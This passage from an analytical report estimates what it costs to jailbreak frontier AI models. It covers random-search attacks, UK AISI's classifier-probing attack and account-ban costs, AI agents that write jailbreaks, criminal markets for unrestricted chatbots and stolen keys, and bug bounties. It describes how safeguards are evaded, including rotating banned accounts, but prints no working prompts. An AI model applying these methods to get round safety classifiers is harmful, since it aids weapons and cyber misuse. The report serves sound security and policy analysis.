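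This kind of skill is fairly easy to replace. An attacker could run a few hundred random attacks, see which components help, drop the rest and run some more. However, the comparison can't show how much an expert is worth in general. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 components as the program and spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, and could not tailor them to a particular model. An expert free to invent a new method might find weaknesses that no combination of these components exposes.

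At these prices, an attacker facing a weakly defended model might as well spend the money on queries as hire the expert. FAR.AI's figures imply a cost of about $3.65 per random attack on Grok and $5 on Gemini. If the expert's attacks cost the same to test, hiring the expert would save the attacker at most about $53 on Grok and $267 on Gemini. At $150 an hour, those savings would cover 21 minutes and under two hours of the expert's time. The real savings would be smaller, because promising attacks go through more rounds of testing.

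The $58 figure assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find some of the building blocks in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. But developers tend to block exact copies of well-known jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues adapted most of the components themselves, and the $58 doesn't include the cost of that work.

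### How FAR.AI estimates a cost in dollars

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: what the testers spent on a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Since an attacker may need only one jailbreak, Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first. Their formula has four parts:

cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

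- The price per query comes from the length of the messages and the developer's published rates.
- The attacker tests every attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors go through 103 in total, enough to tell fairly reliably whether an attack works 75% of the time or 85%. If one attack in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 queries.
- The number of attacks tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are in the pool.
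- The correction raises the cost when the successes are all variations on one idea, because the attacker then has to find that idea.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
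| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The estimates vary widely with the method. For breaking Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks, the simple average is $24 and the fuller estimate is $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first check and tested everything in full would spend $954. The models rank in the same order under all the settings Timm and colleagues use, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single price.

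Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. The expert had found ten for biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version, but none on Grok 4.5. Both results fit UK AISI's experience that companies defend biology best, and they mean that Grok's overall price of $58 doesn't apply to an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon.

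The lower bound of $14,200 needs more care than the other figures because it seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any particular safeguard. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to need at least 333 attempts. If 2,000 attacks had all failed, the bound would roughly double. The bound is also the same for every model and domain in which no attack succeeded.

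The bound also applies only to attackers who search in this way. FAR.AI's attacks did not break GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had broken an earlier configuration with about $900 of expert time. OpenAI's later changes may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably because UK AISI's testers could learn from each refusal and adjust their attacks, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed.

### Newer models

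OpenAI has published some figures on its newer models, but they measure effort and refusals, not the cost of an attack. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search would cost over $1 million, more than the whole budget of an OC3 attacker in RAND's ranking. An attacker who ran a similar search would mostly find jailbreaks that OpenAI had already blocked.

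OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate seems low for a model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but classifiers around the model probably block much of what it doesn't refuse. Astra's higher refusal rate gives an attacker a second strong layer to beat, but nobody can calculate from a refusal rate on known jailbreaks how many hours an expert would need to find a new one.

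### The cost of a $330 attack

In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which relies only on whether the developer's classifier blocked each request. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. One run against them took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. A run against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost $210. Both runs produced universal jailbreaks.

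Besides getting past the classifier, UK AISI needed an ordinary jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing, though it says these are much easier to develop. Answers from Anthropic's system at first averaged 25.5% on a rubric of technical details, and basic improvements to the prompts raised this to 68%.

The $330 covers only the cost of running a method that UK AISI had spent months developing. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI withheld some details and all of its code, so a criminal would have less information to work from. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets, who would struggle to implement such a method. In that case, the classifiers did their intended job, and the result mainly shows how they perform against more skilled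 attackers with larger query budgets.

UK AISI also developed and ran its attack on accounts that OpenAI would not ban. Repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, so an ordinary attacker would have to keep replacing accounts.

A rough estimate of the full cost needs some assumptions:

- An outsider with relevant skills needs 12 weeks of full-time work to rebuild the attack from what UK AISI has published. At $150 an hour, 480 hours cost $72,000.
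- The classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries.
- Each replacement account costs $20, including the effort of setting it up.
- The developer bans an account after a fixed number of flags.

| | No bans | Ban after 1,000 flags | Ban after 100 flags | Ban after 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost: rebuilding the attack | $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Queries for one run | $330 | $330 | $330 | $330 |
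| Accounts lost in one run | 0 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Cost of those accounts | $0 | $6,600 | $66,000 | $660,000 |
| Total for the first run | $72,330 | $78,930 | $138,330 | $732,330 |
| Total for 26 weekly runs | $81,000 | $252,000 | $1.8 million | $17 million |

Without bans, queries make up less than half a percent of the first run's cost, and nearly all the rest is skilled labor. An attacker who had to invent the method would pay more. Three researchers working for four months would put in about 2,000 hours and cost $300,000.

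Once a run has produced a universal jailbreak, each further question costs little more than an ordinary query until the developer blocks the jailbreak. The last row of the table covers a case where the developer does this every week for six months and the attacker reruns the whole search each time. In that case, the developer's ban policy matters more than the expert's wage. An OC3 attacker with $1 million could afford the project if bans came after 1,000 flags but not if they came after 100.

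Assuming weekly runs may overstate the attacker's costs. When Anthropic's researchers ran the attack for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a single run produced 135 variants, so blocking one might leave others working. The developer might also never notice the jailbreak. But $20 may be far too little if the developer checks identities, and someone who opens 33,000 accounts is likely to attract attention before finishing the search.

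Paying people to attack by hand wouldn't avoid bans. The red-teamers who tested the 2026 classifiers made about 116 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 3,700 hours that produced the one human success against the original version would amount to about 430,000 attempts, the same order of magnitude as an automated run.

The split between fixed and marginal cost also affects who would buy an attack. A group that develops a jailbreak only for itself must pay the full $72,000, while a seller with ten customers could recover that amount by charging each $7,200. These figures don't establish whether anyone in criminal markets sells attacks of this quality.

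### Is AI replacing the hired expert?

Instead of hiring an expert, an attacker could have an AI model write the jailbreaks. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff et al., 2025) tested this with four models that reason at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each held conversations with other models and tried to persuade them to give harmful answers. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, puts the attacks' overall success rate at 97%. One of the researchers wrote most of the code and ran the experiments, so the human effort was small.

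All four attackers date from 2025, and current models should be better at jailbreaking. Another result in the same survey also points to low costs. Other researchers trained attackers with only about a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to jailbreak much larger models. But an overall success rate combines results from weak and strong targets, so it is little evidence about the best-defended models.

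Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three frontier models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed, running on local hardware with no human expert involved. It worked through 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five other models judged the answer harmful.

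| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the target's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| The same search, cyber requests only | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Each success is a harmful answer to one request, which is much less than a universal jailbreak. Someone who needed 30 particular answers could expect one or two at a rate of 5%, and probably none at the rate for cyber requests on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker on Fable 5.1 than on the other two models, so the newest model may not be weaker. He also did not model the filters and monitoring that developers add in production, which would lower the success rates.

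More computing power would not have helped this attacker much. Over half of the successful searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step, and few succeeded as late as the third. Franco abandoned a second adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. By contrast, UK AISI's attack could make progress over hundreds of thousands of queries because its designers had found a way to get useful feedback from a classifier that only blocks or allows. An attacker who rents more computers still needs someone to design a search that uses them well.

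So far, AI seems to have replaced the routine part of the expert's work. It can produce variations, try them and keep what works, which is enough to break a weakly defended model or get a single answer. On the evidence here, people still invented the methods that beat the strongest safeguards. This could change quickly. Coding agents can already do days of skilled software work, so reproducing UK AISI's attack, which took a researcher several weeks, might now take less time. If AI takes over more of the labor, the $72,000 in the estimate would fall, while the cost of lost accounts would stay about the same.

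### Whether the answers are worth the price

A cheap jailbreak is poor value if it makes the model much less accurate. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% with no limit on how long it could reason. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise a request, because a weak model often fails to decipher the question.

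For an attacker using the stronger model, a 7.7% loss of accuracy raises the cost per correct answer by about 8%, which would rarely change anyone's plans. Under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the same model lost only 2% of its accuracy, and between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests got past the classifiers on the three models that had them. Some elaborate disguises evaded the classifiers over half the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifiers. An attacker who pays for a better method therefore gets both more answers and better ones.

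These figures may slightly overstate how well the jailbreaks work. The researchers tried ten ways of phrasing each question and reported the best score for each jailbreak, but a real attacker who didn't have the correct answers couldn't pick the best phrasing as reliably. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to answer than the open-ended ones that would come up in a weapons project.

Jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the questions that depended most on recall and 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average, even though the version tested had no refusal training. So a jailbreak that is good enough for looking up facts could be a much worse purchase for someone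 who wants the model to carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

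## What do criminal markets for jailbreaks sell?

Sellers on criminal forums offer jailbreak text, subscriptions to jailbreaks that the seller keeps updating, stolen or resold accounts, and chatbots advertised as unrestricted. Most cost less than $200 a month. When researchers have examined the chatbots, they have usually found an ordinary model that somebody else built. Investigators have not documented anyone on these forums selling an attack as good as UK AISI's.

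### The first systematic measurement

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from the 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the remainder by hand left 25 advertisements for 14 malicious AI services. The researchers also found 198 free projects of the same kind on two public websites that host chatbots.

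The services were harder to get than to find. Two sellers gave the researchers free copies, and seven sold them working ones. Three others took payment and delivered nothing, and another refused to sell after the researchers asked too many questions.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine services and sent each one a set of malicious requests three times. They measured quality partly by how often a request for malicious code produced code that compiled, meaning a computer could at least run it.

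| Service | Price | What was behind it | Requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 22% |
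| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An open-weight model without refusals | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Buyers could not judge a product's quality by its price. WolfGPT's buyers paid $150 for a connection to an older OpenAI model that had few restrictions, so it contained no jailbreak. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working in January 2024, when OpenAI retired the models they used.

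When Lin and colleagues asked for exploits for two known flaws in a piece of call-center software, the services produced 22 that compiled, but none of them worked. The services' phishing emails were also poor. Volunteers recognized 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT.

WormGPT, the best-known service, took in $28,325 from 84 payments in about two months of 2023, although it was one of the three that never delivered what the researchers had paid for. Other buyers also complained that they had received nothing. The revenue shows that people were willing to pay for an unrestricted chatbot, but not that they got one.

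The quality results are out of date, since a seller who connects buyers to a current model can offer far better code, but sellers still resell other companies' models.

### Newer chatbots, same suppliers

WormGPT's first version closed in 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions that the security company Cato Networks examined. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. In both, the seller had added a system prompt (hidden instructions that the model receives with every request) that told the model to ignore its usual rules. Such products typically cost €60 to €100 a month, and some sellers offered private set-ups for €5,000.

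The most detailed analysis is ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, which examines Kriminal, a chatbot whose operators told criminals it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown found that the website's code listed Grok as the main model for every chat. When researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it said it was Grok 4, and it also gave them its system prompt. Paid plans ran from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800.

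The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, for long documents. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the code is the only evidence for this, and that the figure of 2,300 active users comes from Kriminal's own advertising.

Kriminal's top plan costs more each month than the $58 FAR.AI spent on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Kriminal's customers mainly pay to avoid the work of finding a jailbreak and maintaining an account. The jailbreak itself is probably worth very little.

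Other sellers avoid jailbreaks by running a model themselves. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which a seller advertised in August 2026 as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Researchers at the security company Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The seller advertised it for $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to $47 on the seller's website. The cheapest plan gave an explanation and source code in response to a request for a program to control someone else's computer, but Sophos didn't run the code. Running a model on their own machines helps sellers because AI companies can't patch it.

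Buyers could often get something similar for free. According to SiliconANGLE, ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly published models labeled as uncensored or similar, which users downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those users presumably had no criminal purpose, but having so many free alternatives limits what anyone can charge for an unrestricted chatbot of ordinary quality.

The best evidence on whether criminals find these products useful comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They used a computer to sort 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, and read about 3,200 closely. They found many people asking for free access to criminal chatbots and speculating about them, but no significant evidence of beginners using one successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. The apparent developers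 of one well-known product wrote that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

### Jailbreak text and subscriptions

Jailbreak text is easy to copy but hard to keep working. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had early success with jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots. From late 2024, however, users complained that methods were getting harder to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because nobody else can update a copy that a user has downloaded. The users considered those models much less capable.

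Some sellers respond by offering updates. Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums, reports that jailbreak services with reusable templates cost $50 to $200 a month. One, BRUTUS, covered several mainstream models. Group-IB also describes a template, apparently from the same seller, that went on sale in October. By December, defenders had added it to public detection rules, and a few weeks later the seller released a second version with new methods. Group-IB gives no success rate for either version and doesn't say how well defended the target models were.

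Customers who buy a subscription like this are jointly hiring a jailbreaker, because they pay for future repairs as well as the current text. Whether the subscription can make money depends on the target. If the jailbreaker's time costs $150 an hour, six subscribers paying $200 a month would cover a seven-hour jailbreak in the first month. Covering the 3,700 hours behind the one human success against Anthropic's original classifiers would take 2,775 monthly payments. Group-IB estimates that criminal chatbots, a related but larger product category, have just over 1,000 subscribers in total.

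Sellers also give jailbreaks away to build a reputation. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a newcomer to a Russian-language forum who in March 2026 posted a free tutorial on bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. The poster wrote in the tutorial that they wanted to earn trust, according to Cato Networks (2026). Less than three months later, the poster was marketing an automated tool that combined Claude Opus 4.8 with another model and 14 conventional scanning programs to look for weaknesses in websites.

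This is a real but modest example of jailbreaking skill being sold as a product. The tutorial recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused, so the jailbreak was evidently not reliable. Scanning websites for weaknesses is also routine work for lawful security testers, so getting a model to help with it may be easier than getting help with a weapon.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 gave sellers a chance to advertise something better. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, another security company, covers the first week. ZeroFox found no offers on the messaging service Telegram of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, but it did find someone who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Opus 4.8, and didn't name a price. On a forum, another person claimed on June 10 to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on security topics, and shared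 the complete file with other members.

ZeroFox reported the claim about Fable 5 without saying anyone had verified it. If the file contained a universal jailbreak, its creator gave up a possible bounty by sharing it. But a week is a short time to look for offers, and Anthropic cut off public access to Fable 5 during that week, so sellers had little reason to advertise.

### Stolen and resold accounts

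Access to ordinary models seems to be the busiest part of the market. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help evading bans. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), criminals with little money often default to free tools and stolen access.

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Cohen and Fogel traced a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60% (*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, 2026). Part of the supply came from AI servers that companies had left open to the internet without a password. Decoy servers run by their employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, although a separate campaign with different aims accounted for most of the traffic by late January. The sessions show that criminals were looking for exposed AI systems, but not how many customers the marketplace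 had.

Many of those customers may have wanted only cheap AI. Forum users complained about reaching their usage limits, and a discount attracts people who have no interest in getting past safeguards. A model can still refuse requests made with a stolen key, but losing the key matters little to an attacker.

The earlier estimate for Boundary Point Jailbreaking assumed that each replacement account would cost $20, but the person who wrote the Claude tutorial reported paying $4 for a Claude key. At that price, if a developer banned accounts after 100 flags, 26 weekly runs would cost about $424,000 instead of $1.8 million, bringing them within an OC3 attacker's $1 million budget. If bans came after ten flags, the runs would still cost $3.5 million. Even with bans after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 86,000 keys, and nobody has shown that the market could supply that many working ones.

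Criminals already replace keys in this way on a smaller scale. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who ran a political channel with about 17,000 subscribers. He used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write posts, set up servers and rotate stolen API keys.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for selling stolen access to AI models together with a way past their safeguards. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content with OpenAI models on its cloud service. The thieves collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group then sold access to buyers abroad, CyberScoop reports, and users generated thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules.

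Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December and later identified four of them. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the images allegedly included sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent. It also says the defendants used "technical circumvention measures" as well as stolen keys. Microsoft alleged in the amended complaint that one defendant had adapted the group's software to Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

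These are allegations, but they are better evidence than a forum advertisement because the company making them could examine activity on its own systems. They show that criminals have packaged a bypass so that customers need neither jailbreaking skill nor their own account. The bypass worked on an image generator's safeguards in 2024, and the case doesn't show that anyone could do the same to today's safeguards against misuse for weapons or cyberattacks.

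### Advertisements for skilled people

Criminals also try to hire AI specialists directly. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or partner with people who can use AI on someone else's behalf. Several forum users who had previously recruited programmers and con artists were now advertising for prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for AI models. According to The Record, Cato also found some evidence of criminals recruiting AI experts to build custom models without restrictions.

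This is more direct support for premise 2, that attackers can buy jailbreaking skill, than any chatbot subscription is. But it is evidence only of demand. Sophos doesn't report what the jobs paid or whether anyone qualified took them, and a prompt engineer might write scam messages and never attack a safeguard.

### Listings are not sales

Counts of forum activity have grown, but they are hard to interpret. By the end of September 2025, Group-IB had found 251 posts requesting or offering jailbreaks, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Even if all 251 appeared in 2025, that would be fewer than one a day. The count also gives a beginner's request for a free jailbreak the same weight as a professional's offer to sell one.

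Academic counts are low too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a search of three forums for the names of known unrestricted models. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings collected were relevant, though such a search misses products sold under unfamiliar names. Hughes and colleagues tracked 11 AI-related topics, including one on WormGPT and jailbreaks, and none exceeded 100 threads in a month. Their software left many threads unsorted, so the real numbers are higher.

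Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to make the market look large and effective. Group-IB's figures, for instance, appear on a page promoting its own testing service. This incentive matters less when companies find that a product is worse than advertised, as ThreatDown did with Kriminal, and when they publish the code that supports the finding. Their claims about growth and what buyers achieve deserve more doubt, especially when the companies are repeating what a seller said.

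Forums also give a distorted picture of who is buying. Hughes and colleagues deliberately studied the ordinary cybercrime underground, not organized crime groups or states. Sophos notes that some criminals may avoid forum discussions and experiment quietly. These buyers could have the most money and the best reasons to keep a jailbreak secret.

### Is anyone selling a jailbreak for a well-defended model?

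None of these investigations documents the sale of a working universal jailbreak for a well-defended model. Of the closest candidates, Kriminal relied on a weakly defended model, nobody has publicly tested BRUTUS against a well-defended one, and the person who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 gave the file away. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This could mean that nobody has a good jailbreak for them, or that a few people have one that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

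The lack of evidence counts more against open sales to criminals in general than against occasional private sales. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such jailbreaks are on sale to the general criminal public. A market like that would almost certainly leave traces, say 95% of the time, so finding none should reduce the 50% to about 5%. Suppose the person also thinks there is a 50% chance of occasional private sales, which might leave a public trace only 20% of the time. Finding none should then reduce that 50% only to about 44%. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results would remain under most reasonable assumptions.

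Anthropic's bounty is another reason to expect any such sales to be private. A seller charging $200 a month would need 130 monthly payments to earn the $26,000 that a subscriber might collect by reporting the jailbreak. The seller would do better with one rich customer who wants exclusive use and has no interest in the bounty. Brokers already sell software exploits roughly this way.

The person who develops such a jailbreak may not be a regular on criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new techniques because it lacks the money, skills and organization for research. It mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments have already developed. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which came from a government institute, fits this pattern. An attacker who wanted something comparable would probably have to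 recruit a researcher, and the public would be more likely to hear of the recruitment through a prosecution or a leak than through a forum advertisement.

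## What do lawful and government buyers pay for attacking skill?

AI developers are the main lawful buyers of jailbreaking skill. They pay bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks and hire firms to attack their models before release. Governments have bought a related skill, breaking into phones and computers, for much longer, and they usually want to keep what they buy secret. The prices governments pay are probably the best guide to what a private buyer might pay for a jailbreak.

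### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has a standing bounty for jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers and produce detailed answers about biological threats. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is now $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic offered $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI also doubled the reward for its biology bounty in July 2026, when it made the bounty permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

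| Program | What the finder must do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Find a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, current | Get detailed answers to a set of biology questions with a universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
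| OpenAI, April 2026 | Answer five biology questions with one prompt | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Defeat a set biology challenge with a universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

The 2025 program gives some idea of how much a developer values reports of reusable jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts. In both cases, only the first to succeed could collect.

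Participants in either company's program must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose jailbreaks (including those Anthropic has fixed), test questions, classifier details, information about the models or other participants' names. The NDA in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

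Neither company states on its program page how many people take part or how much it has paid them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's bounty and other red-teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

### What a bounty reveals about price

A $50,000 reward for a jailbreak shows what one buyer offers, not what the jailbreak costs to find or what another buyer would pay. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) makes the same distinction for software flaws. In its model, the price depends on how useful the product is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets exclusive use, the legal risk and the available substitutes. The cost of finding a flaw limits the supply but doesn't determine the price by itself. A company that pays a bounty buys a report so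 that it can fix the flaw, and it gains little from exclusive use.

Anthropic's $35,000 bounty would pay for about 233 hours of work at $150 an hour. Red-teamers had one success in 3,700 hours against the original classifiers, and at that rate the bounty pays less than $10 an hour. An expert who needed only 40 hours would earn $875 an hour. The bounty therefore makes financial sense mainly for people who expect to be much faster than average. Others presumably take part out of interest or to build a reputation, though an NDA makes a reputation harder to build.

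Anthropic also gives participants free access to its latest model with the classifiers running. An attacker would have to pay for queries and replace banned accounts, so even a collected bounty may understate an attacker's costs.

Schechter's proposal to keep raising a reward until somebody collects it would give a better estimate, but outsiders can use it only if they know when somebody has collected. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because nobody had won it, because too few people applied or because it considered newer models more dangerous. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's software bounties offer a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. The reward for a universal biology jailbreak falls between the two, but that may reflect the going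 rate for security researchers more than the difficulty of the work.

A bounty sets a rough minimum price for private sales. Someone with a biology jailbreak that qualifies for $35,000 from Anthropic has little reason to accept less from a stranger, and would probably want extra for the legal risk. But Anthropic pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion, so a finder who expected only half the maximum might sell for a little over $17,500. A private buyer also can't stop a dishonest seller from collecting the bounty afterward, so a sensible buyer would offer less.

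### Does secrecy push finders to publish or sell?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that people who find jailbreaks often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper has looked for jailbreaks independently, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

Several companies have hardly any channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programs for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, along with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

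OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks, but finders must win a place in the program, accept an NDA with no end date, and let the company grade their work against a rubric they can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist testers, which gives them a reason to grade harshly.

A finder who rejects these terms can keep the jailbreak secret, publish it or sell it. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X, but the evidence for sales is much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's view that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel paid well, but they name nobody who has done so. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to work with firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

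A jailbreak that is for sale would be more useful to a well-funded attacker than a published one. Any attacker can use a published jailbreak for free, but the developer can also see it and start on a fix. A jailbreak sold to one careful buyer might go unnoticed for months.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the fix could help someone cause serious harm. An attacker would also learn what to aim for from the test questions and classifier details, and Anthropic withheld parts of its threat models in 2025 to avoid encouraging attempts. These reasons are weaker once the developer has fixed the jailbreak. It may still work on another company's model, but that is a reason to warn the other company. The current NDAs don't clearly allow participants to give that warning.

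Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure program. It says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open than the biology program. Anybody can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. That makes it better for finders who want credit, but it pays nothing, so those who want money have no bounty to compare with a criminal's offer. If the argument about minimum prices is right, a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 could be cheaper to buy than a biology jailbreak that took the same effort.

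Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics. Finally, they want an independent body to receive reports, alert every affected company and pay finders. Such a body has handled software flaws since 1988. These changes would probably make freelance finders more expensive for criminals to recruit, but would do little about experts who work for the attacker from the start and never intend to report anything.

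### Firms that sell AI red-teaming

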